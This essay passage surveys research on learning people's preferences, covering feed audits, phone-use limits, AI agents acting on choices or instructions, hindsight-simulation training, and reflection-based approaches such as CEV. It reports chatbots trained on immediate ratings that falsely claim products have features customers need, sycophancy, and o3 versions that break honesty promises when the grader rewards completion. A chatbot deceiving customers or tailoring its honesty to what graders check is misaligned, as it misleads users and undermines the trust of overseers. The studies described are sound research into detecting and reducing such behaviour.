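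All these differences are statistically significant, but those in the first two rows are small. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from Twitter's ranking would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. The slight overall advantage therefore probably came from tweets about other subjects.

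Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. So for political tweets, engagement and stated preferences favour different feeds. The audit compared what the two feeds contained and did not track what the 806 participants clicked, so the evidence about engagement comes from Twitter's experiments and the algorithm's predictions. Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier.

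### Ranking by the answers

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed was bound to match stated preferences better, so its other effects are of more interest.

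The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents, and less hostile, almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already agree with.

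Milli and colleagues also tested a different way to break ties between tweets. Suppose someone wants seven of the twenty tweets, is indifferent to eight and rejects five. The feed needs three of the eight, and the original method picks them at random. When the method favoured tweets without hostility instead, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. But this rule adds a goal that did not come from the user's answers.

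Earlier research on Facebook had found the opposite pattern for race and religion, with ranking by engagement increasing people's exposure to their own groups and ranking by stated preference reducing it. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference, which asking people to reflect would not remove. The Twitter result could also be due to the tweets available. A reader might welcome a civil argument from an opponent, but Twitter's engagement algorithm had selected about half of the tweets in the pool, and few of them may have been civil.

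The audit covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The algorithm also has some influence on the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts it has shown them.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people choices that, unlike survey answers, affected their money and their phones. Their main results come from 1,933 American adults with Android phones, whom they followed in the spring and summer of 2020. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long participants used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, their combined use of these averaged 153 minutes a day.

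The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. A quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They learned about the bonus three weeks before that period began. Sixty percent of participants got a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app stopped working when the time ran out. Most people could postpone the block, though some had to wait up to 20 minutes first.

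| Result | Change in minutes per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, while it was paid | −56 | Measured |
| Bonus, first three weeks afterwards | −19 | Measured |
| Bonus, next three weeks | −12 | Measured |
| Access to limits, average over 12 weeks | −22 | Measured |
| No self-control problems, in the long run | −48 | Model |

The lasting effect of the bonus suggests that use is habit-forming. The limits were optional, so people's use of them is evidence about self-control. In the last three weeks of the study, 78% of those with access still had limits strict enough to have reduced their original use. People wanted $4.20 on average to give up the feature for three weeks, and 58% were willing to forgo at least some money to keep it.

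Of the 22 minutes a day that the limits freed up, people spent about 12 on other phone apps, for which they were less likely to have set limits. Both treatments reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as using the phone for longer than intended. The bonus also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant.

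### From 22 minutes to 48

In its abstract, *Digital Addiction* attributes 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This is more than twice the measured effect of the limits, and the difference comes from the paper's model.

In the model, someone thinking ahead values x hours of use at u(x). When the time comes, they choose as if it were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. Past use also builds up a habit s, which makes further use more attractive and develops according to

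s(t+1) = ρ · (s(t) + x(t)),

where each period t lasts three weeks and ρ determines how much of the habit carries over. Allcott and colleagues estimate the rest from the experiment:

1. The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar per hour reduces it by about 22 minutes.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes. If they removed all temptation, γ is about $1.09 an hour.
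3. The bonus effect faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, which gives ρ ≈ 0.30. With the other estimates, this means that each minute of regular daily use eventually adds about 0.49 minutes through habit.
4. The long-run reduction without temptation, D, must therefore satisfy D = 24.3 + 0.49D, so D is about 48 minutes, or 31% of 153.

Including habit therefore doubles the estimate. But if habit worked this way, the limits should have become more effective as people's habits weakened. With the estimates above, the effect should have grown from 24 minutes to about 41 by the last three weeks. Instead it shrank slightly, and in the final week it was 19 minutes. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people's motivation to use the limits faded enough to outweigh the weakening habit.

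The true figure could also be higher than 48. People often postponed their blocks, so the limits probably did not remove all temptation. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger estimates, as did reweighting the sample to resemble American adults more closely. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal use, and the feature alone would probably have had less effect. We can be fairly confident that limits offered in this way reduce use by about 20 minutes a day over three months. The 31% is a plausible long-run estimate that the experiment did not observe.

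People also vary widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song give model-based estimates in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that short-form video has grown greatly since 2020, which may have changed both the kind and the amount of addictive use.

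People can overuse something they value highly. The brief estimates that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, based on a loss of $4.62 per user every three weeks. It also cites estimates that a single social media platform gives American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

### What answers and limits can identify

The Twitter survey shows which content people approve of when they consider tweets one at a time, without scrolling. This is useful for detecting temptation, but people may say what they think they ought to want. The survey also can't show how much they would give up to get the feed they describe. Phone limits show how much time people want to spend and how much they value enforcing that limit, but a half-hour limit on Twitter doesn't show which tweets they want to see in that time.

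Like the binding course in the gym example, a phone limit sets a person's earlier choice against a later one, such as a decision made in the morning against the urge to use the phone at night. Applied to people's original use, the limits they set would have cut 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed the blocks. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. This definition favours the earlier choice, which is a normative assumption.

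Limits also miss fully naive people, who see no need to set them. The participants were only partly naive. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, and the model implies that people underestimate temptation by about a quarter.

Another result suggests that people may know what will follow from their choices and still not act on it, like Sidgwick's champagne drinker. Participants predicted quite accurately that the bonus would still affect their use after the payments stopped, so they understood that cutting down makes it easier to use less later. Yet those who knew that a bonus was coming hardly cut down beforehand, although this would have helped them earn it. Their response in the second half of the waiting period was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

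### When choices predict better than instructions

People may also have a settled preference and fail to describe it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well an AI agent can act for someone when it sees their past choices and when it sees their written instructions. They asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Each participant then chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers counted how many of these choices each agent had predicted. Any of these decisions, including the agents', could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

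| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over people's own instructions is statistically significant but small. Just two choices from the harder questions were enough to match people's own instructions. The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information in the choices can be put into words. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, and mentioned terms such as "expected" and "value" far less often. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the instructions it wrote did no better than people's own, but it predicted 74% of choices when given Claude's instructions.

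Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People were poor at telling which would work better for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent when they had to pick one to act for them, which is not significantly better than guessing.

The difference was largest for people who showed patterns like the Allais paradox. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory the person should choose the same prize both times. Each additional such pattern lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the choices by 2.6.

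An agent can predict a person's choices without finding their idealised preferences. Suppose a participant writes "take the higher average payment" and then repeatedly takes the safer option. The study counts the instruction as a failure. But the instruction may be a bad description of what the person wants, or it may be what they would want after thinking it through, in which case the choices are lapses. An agent that copies the choices will score well either way. The Twitter audit did the opposite and judged the feeds by what people said. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias makes their choices differ from their statements.

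Developers face the same decision when they train a system on both kinds of evidence. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the choices and the instructions. When the two implied different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think this difference fits the companies' different training methods. The kind of preference a model acts on may therefore depend on which company made it, even if the person delegating the decision never chose between the two kinds.

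### Feeds that take instructions

At the time of the Twitter audit, platforms had little stated preference data to use. Users seldom answered surveys or pressed buttons such as "see less often". Language models now make it possible to tell a feed in words what to show. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a written request r to the usual score for showing item i to user u:

score(u, i, r) = engagement score(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

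Here v is an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request, and w is the weight on the request. A language model would be too slow to judge every item on a service with billions of items, so the researchers used one to produce 220,000 simulated judgements about films and trained a faster system to imitate them. This system can handle a new request almost immediately.

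Carroll and colleagues tested written requests with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each participant looked for films for eight minutes using written requests plus filters for genre and decade, and for eight minutes using only the filters. On a seven-point scale, written requests raised satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7 and the sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4. Participants marked 16% of recommendations "Interested" with requests and 14% without, but the difference was not significant. Carroll and colleagues count these clicks as engagement, but they resemble stated preferences because participants didn't have to watch the films. The viewer who kept *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months would presumably have clicked "Interested" too.

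The weight w determines how much the request can override past behaviour. Platforms usually set such weights by experiment, and if they judge the results by time spent, they could end up with a w close to zero. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could let users set the weight themselves.

Users must still know what to ask for. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people leave out important details when they describe the feed they want, such as how much sarcasm they will accept in a humorous one. In an experiment with 400 people, the researchers tested an AI interviewer that asked about such details. Of its users, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one they had described unaided, while 29% preferred the original.

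Several large platforms introduced written controls for their feeds in 2026. People on Threads can post a request for more or less of a topic, which changes their feed for three days (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). In June, Instagram extended its topic controls to its main feed, though users still could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). In October, Facebook began to let people add or remove interests through a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). YouTube offers a separate custom feed, where people can, for example, request short guided meditations after work (Thurrott, *YouTube Launches AI-Powered Custom Feed in the US*).

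These controls let people express wishes that their viewing history would not reveal, but they do little about temptation. Someone who asked YouTube for meditations can change the request to celebrity gossip at any time or go back to the standard feed. YouTube also warns that what people watch in the custom feed may influence their main recommendations. With Phone Dashboard, by contrast, a change to a limit took effect only the next day, so someone who wanted more time at eleven at night could at most postpone the block.

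## Chatbot advice judged after the outcome is known

Phone limits give weight to what people decide before they are tempted. People can also judge a choice once they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train chatbots on these later judgements, because people lack this information when they rate an answer on the spot.

The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution but can see only the prices of the three on offer. The chatbot can also see the product details, which show that all three have only 4K. One version of the chatbot claimed that options A and C had 8K, and the customer bought A for $1,021. Another version said that none of them did, and the customer bought nothing. If customers rate the service as soon as the conversation ends, the first version will probably get the better rating, because its customer believes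 they have bought an 8K television.

Training on immediate ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising people's hopes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. People also seem to like flattery for its own sake. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which participants preferred flattering chatbots to franker ones, even when the flattering ones gave them bad advice.

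### Foresight value and hindsight value

At the end of the conversation, the customer can only predict how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the utility that the customer expects at this point the foresight value. The hindsight value is the utility of what actually follows:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, γ discounts later rewards, and the sum runs over the steps after the conversation.

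The chatbot's answer x can change the foresight value in two ways. It influences the customer's action a(x), such as buying option A. It also influences b(s|x), the probability that the customer gives to each possible state of the world s, such as option A having 8K. For a single purchase,

foresight value = Σ b(s|x) · U(s, a(x)).

Liang and colleagues' method, hindsight simulation, uses an AI model to simulate the outcome and shows it to the rater before asking for feedback. This replaces the customer's beliefs with the simulator's, w(s):

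expected hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s, a(x)).

Because w does not depend on x, the answer can now change the value only by changing what the customer does. To keep w independent, developers have to exclude the conversation from the simulator's input. Otherwise the simulator might simulate a delighted customer based on the claim that option A has 8K.

Suppose that a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. The customer is 90% sure that the chatbot's claim is true, and the simulator gives it a probability of 5%. The two answers are then worth:

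| Chatbot's answer | Customer's action | Foresight value | Expected hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A has 8K (false) | Buys A | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| None of them has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Immediate ratings favour the false answer over the true one, but ratings made in hindsight reverse this. They also remove the reward for exaggeration. If the customer was going to buy a suitable television anyway, extra praise might raise their confidence from 80% to 95% and the foresight value from 0.6 to 0.9, but it wouldn't change the hindsight value.

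Rating advice after the outcome is known rewards good results, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty. A chatbot would still score well if it hurried a customer into buying the right television by falsely claiming that stock was running out. The rater sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a pleasant manner may still raise the score slightly.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method tolerates an inaccurate simulator because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. This is correct, but the errors can still do harm. In the example, buying option A has an expected hindsight value of 2w − 1, where w is the simulator's probability that option A has 8K. If the simulator puts this at 30% instead of 5%, buying is worth −0.4 and the true answer still scores higher.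 At 70%, buying is worth 0.4, and training rewards the false claim again.

Errors in both directions may partly cancel over thousands of examples, but consistent errors will not. If a simulator has learned about televisions mostly from advertisements, a chatbot trained with it will learn to talk people into buying them. In the shopping experiments, customers learned the true features of what they had bought, so the main results do not show how much damage a poor simulator would do.

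The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that after N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots is within

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, this margin is 38 at N = 0, about 2.9 after 50 steps and about 0.2 after 100. A television's resolution is obvious on the day it arrives, but advice about a degree or a pension may take decades to prove good or bad. Their guarantee about the resulting feedback also assumes a Boltzmann-rational rater, so it covers people who lack information but not people whose judgement is biased after they have it.

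### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

In the shopping experiments, a customer chose among three products, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service. For each chatbot, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, then tested it on 1,200 new scenarios.

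They defined true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature;
- 1 if it has the feature and the customer has no preference about price;
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the customer also wants to save money.

They compared immediate feedback with two kinds of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase has the required feature. With oracle hindsight, the customer gets all of it. They also used two training methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the chatbot keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them. Liang and colleagues report these averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1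 to 1:

| Feedback | Satisfaction, DPO | True utility, DPO | Satisfaction, PPO | True utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, and they were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. Partial hindsight produced most of the improvement, which is encouraging because real customers rarely find out everything. Even perfect advice would average less than 1, because in some scenarios no product is suitable, and this partly explains why the utilities are only about 0.2.

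A follow-up study shows how the chatbots trained on immediate feedback went wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, varied what Llama-3-8B knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the required feature:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
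| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when it did not. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so customers could learn very little from the claim. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

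The July 2026 version of *RLHS* adds experiments on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, in which hindsight training again works better than training on immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues also tested the trained models for general truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers, models trained with hindsight on shopping alone did better than the original models, and those trained on immediate feedback did worse. The 2026 version reports further gains from hindsight training on two other benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM. Some of what the models learned about telling the truth evidently applies outside shopping, though these benchmarks don't test whether advice suits the person who receives it.

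### Customers who could send it back

Simulated customers might not react as people do, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked for information, received prepared answers from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also keep or return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

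| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots when they rated them immediately, so a company that looked only at these immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

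The study used only ten scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were prepared in advance, so everyone who asked the same model the same question in a scenario got the same reply. The study is therefore good evidence about how people react to true and false advice, but weaker evidence about how often each chatbot gives either kind. A separate check compared the simulated customer with real people in ten training scenarios, 30 people in each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

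### A target the designers already knew

The experiments test whether a training method can recover a preference that the researchers had written down. They decided that the customer wanted 8K, that buying nothing was worth 0 and that a television without 8K was worth −1. They also gave the human participants their requirement. This makes the results easy to check, whereas no such check was possible for Alice and Beth, the fictional diners. But the experiments leave out the harder case of a customer who asks for 8K because an advertisement impressed them and who would be just as happy with 4K. Feedback given in hindsight, if based on the requested specification, would count a 4K television as a failure for this customer.

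The utility scale also contains normative assumptions. A utility of −1 for a disappointing purchase may be too low if the shop offers free returns, since the customer loses only an afternoon, and too high if the customer needed the television for an event that evening.

Real outcomes also show only what happened with the option that someone chose. In one scenario, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight described A as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no complaint, although B would have saved them $180. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, on the researchers' scale, which makes it a mild failure, but a rater with only partial hindsight cannot notice it. Liang and colleagues present this as a shortcoming of partial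 hindsight and warn that the method may encourage chatbots to conceal prices. Non-buyers in the human study learned nothing further, so they would have had no reason to mark down a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase.

### Judging badly after the fact

Knowing the outcome gives people facts they lacked when they received the advice, but it doesn't mean they have reflected on what matters. Nor does it correct for weak self-control, since people may give in to temptation even when they know exactly what will follow. Knowing how the advice turned out can also make people misjudge it.

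Suppose a chatbot advises a homeowner to skip insurance that costs $500 a year, when there is a 1% chance each year of a fire that would cost $300,000. The expected annual loss is $3,000, six times the premium. But there is no fire in 99 out of 100 simulated years, and a rater who is shown one of those years will prefer the advice to skip insurance over the advice to buy it. A reward model fitted to such comparisons would favour going without insurance, because each comparison records which outcome was better and cannot give full weight to how much better it was. The shopping tasks avoid this problem, since a product either has the feature or lacks it.

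Adaptation makes later approval a less reliable test of advice when the decision changes a person's values. A graduate who asks whether to become a nurse or a lawyer may be glad of either career ten years later, because each would have shaped what she cares about. She would then approve of whichever advice she got. For a similar reason, Sidgwick rejected the absence of regret as a test of what is good for a person.

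Real conversations provide some evidence about what happens after people take a chatbot's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The same analysis of a separate set of conversations that users had rated found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

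Anthropic reports that when users appeared to have acted on the advice, approval fell below average for conversations that had distorted their value judgements or actions. For example, some people sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". This fits the idea that people judge advice better after they have seen where it leads. However, people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to rate the conversations favourably. Seeing the outcome does not help if the person interprets it through the same false belief. Someone who ends a friendship because a chatbot has confirmed a conspiracy theory, for instance, may see the lost friend as one more conspirator.

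These ratings come from users who chose to give them, and the researchers inferred from the conversations alone whether people had acted. They also compared different conversations rather than following one group of people over time. Sharma and colleagues add that the high initial ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer. If so, some of the people who let Claude decide for them were getting what they wanted, and calling their deference harmful would require a further normative assumption.

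Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind developers use as a reward signal. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

### Learning from the next message

Developers can avoid simulating outcomes by training on what users write next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to do this without ratings. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains that they wanted only one word. The method adds this complaint to the model's input and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

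This works well for errors that a user notices immediately. The customer with the wrong television might not discover the mistake until it arrives, and might never tell the chatbot. If a user complains about an unwelcome truth, a model that tries to satisfy the complaint in hindsight could also learn to hide such truths.

### Advice that depends on who is checking

A chatbot trained on outcomes could learn to give advice that turns out well, or it could learn to satisfy whoever grades it. The two produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards good advice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

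The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The researchers give both copies the same task and compare what they do. They do not put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

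They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise:

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
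| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On coding tasks, the later versions also tended to favour the grader's preference more, though the strength of the trend varied by task. In another experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original and 86 for the copy.

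Højmark and colleagues did not study chatbots trained on customers' ratings, and versions of o3 without safety training may behave differently from the models people use. But their result matters for hindsight simulation, because better feedback makes the grader harder to fool without ensuring that the chatbot pursues anything beyond the grade. A reward-seeking shopping assistant would tell the truth about the racks on option A, which the customer will check, but might leave out option B, which the customer will never see. Developers could use the same method to look for this, training one copy of the assistant on documents in which graders inspect only the purchased product and another on documents in which they inspect every product. If only the second copy mentioned the cheaper dishwasher, the assistant's honesty would depend on which products it expected graders to inspect.

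## Preferences formed through reflection

People may be unsure what matters to them even when they know how a choice will turn out. Some researchers therefore have people reflect before a machine learns from them, or propose to predict what people would conclude if they reflected. Both approaches avoid having to work out which of a person's past choices were mistakes, but they assume that reflection leads to a definite conclusion and that people have reason to trust it.

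### A conversation about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns one person's values through conversation. In their main study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully. The worker shares a small grid of apples and garbage with three others, each of whom owns a quarter of it, and earns reward only by picking apples. The conversation has three stages:

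1. An algorithm groups recorded episodes by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. The participant says whether the worker was respectful, and why.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others. The participant explains why each one does or doesn't matter, and can go back and revise the earlier comments.
3. The language model estimates how likely the participant is to call each episode in a second set respectful, then asks about the one it is least sure of.

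For the third stage, the researchers measure uncertainty as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". An episode with probabilities of 55% and 45% scores 0.9, and one with 95% and 5% scores 0.1, so the system asks about the first.

The transcript then serves as the person's reward model, so the language model doesn't need to be retrained for each person. To judge a new episode, the model reads the whole transcript and a description of the episode, and returns the more probable label.

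After the conversation, every participant labelled the same 50 episodes, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the predictions. A second study put nine people through the same procedure with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should harm. The main comparison was a system that used examples and explanations chosen in the same way but left out the reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 of each participant's labels:

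| Method | Accuracy, respect | Accuracy, car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The accuracy figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing would score 50%. The pooled network did no better than guessing because people disagreed so much about what respect requires. One participant cared only about whether the worker stayed in its own quarter, while others combined as many as seven considerations.

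Dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but it took time. Participants spent about 18 minutes on the conversation about cars, whereas 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes and produced a more accurate model. The conversation about respect took 16 minutes and did better than 30 labels. GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current language models, which could probably make better use of the same transcripts.

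It is harder to tell whether the conversation brought people closer to their idealised preferences or only gave the model more information about views they already held. Blair and colleagues had no group that labelled the episodes without talking to the system first, so we don't know how much the conversation changed the labels. It did change some people's definitions. Seven of the 21 went back to revise their comments, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. If GPT-3.5 had suggested other features, these people might have settled on other definitions, and the reward model might have predicted those just as well. The researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different suggestions and checking whether their definitions still converged.

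### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of this idea would predict the result of reflection for all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considers what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

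Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The first three conditions roughly match the corrections for information, time to think and self-control, but the third goes further. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that can inspect his mind finds that he in fact hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

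The fourth condition, developing together, is included because people change one another's minds. Predicting what each person would conclude alone would leave out this influence.

Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far to trust an extrapolated wish:

- spread is how unpredictable the wish is;
- muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana;
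- distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. It weighs how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not press cheesecake on anyone today, but it should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

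The essay describes a goal but not a method for reaching it. Yudkowsky says that the AI takes a description of Fred's brain, does "something complicated" and produces his volition. Even with a perfect description, the AI would need normative assumptions to decide that Fred's hatred is a fault to reduce and that his belief about killing is a value to keep. The essay gives no formula for weighing strong wishes against widely shared ones, and no rule for how far into the future to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive and let the outcome determine whether others, such as chimpanzees, should also count.

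He expected the procedure to correct some of these choices by working out what procedure people would want and then replacing itself. But the programmers would still have to choose where it started, and he accepted that different starting points might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He also warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

### Reliance that a user would endorse

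Chatbot developers now appeal to reflection on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its chatbot and is used in training it. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the text, say that Claude should not encourage people to depend on it when this isn't in their interest, but they accept reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and can reasonably leave that to Claude. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

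In Yudkowsky's terms, these are short-distance extrapolations, because the user would readily agree with them after hearing an explanation. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should go no further, since they are bad at predicting what others would conclude and too fond of interfering for others' own good. Askell and Carlsmith similarly tell Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

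The passage on reliance explains endorsement through examples and doesn't say how long the imagined reflection lasts or what prompts it. This hardly matters for the programmer who just wants working code, but it can matter for a student who is content to let Claude draft every essay. She might endorse this after five minutes' thought because it saves time, but might not after talking with a favourite teacher.

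### Why reflection may not have one result

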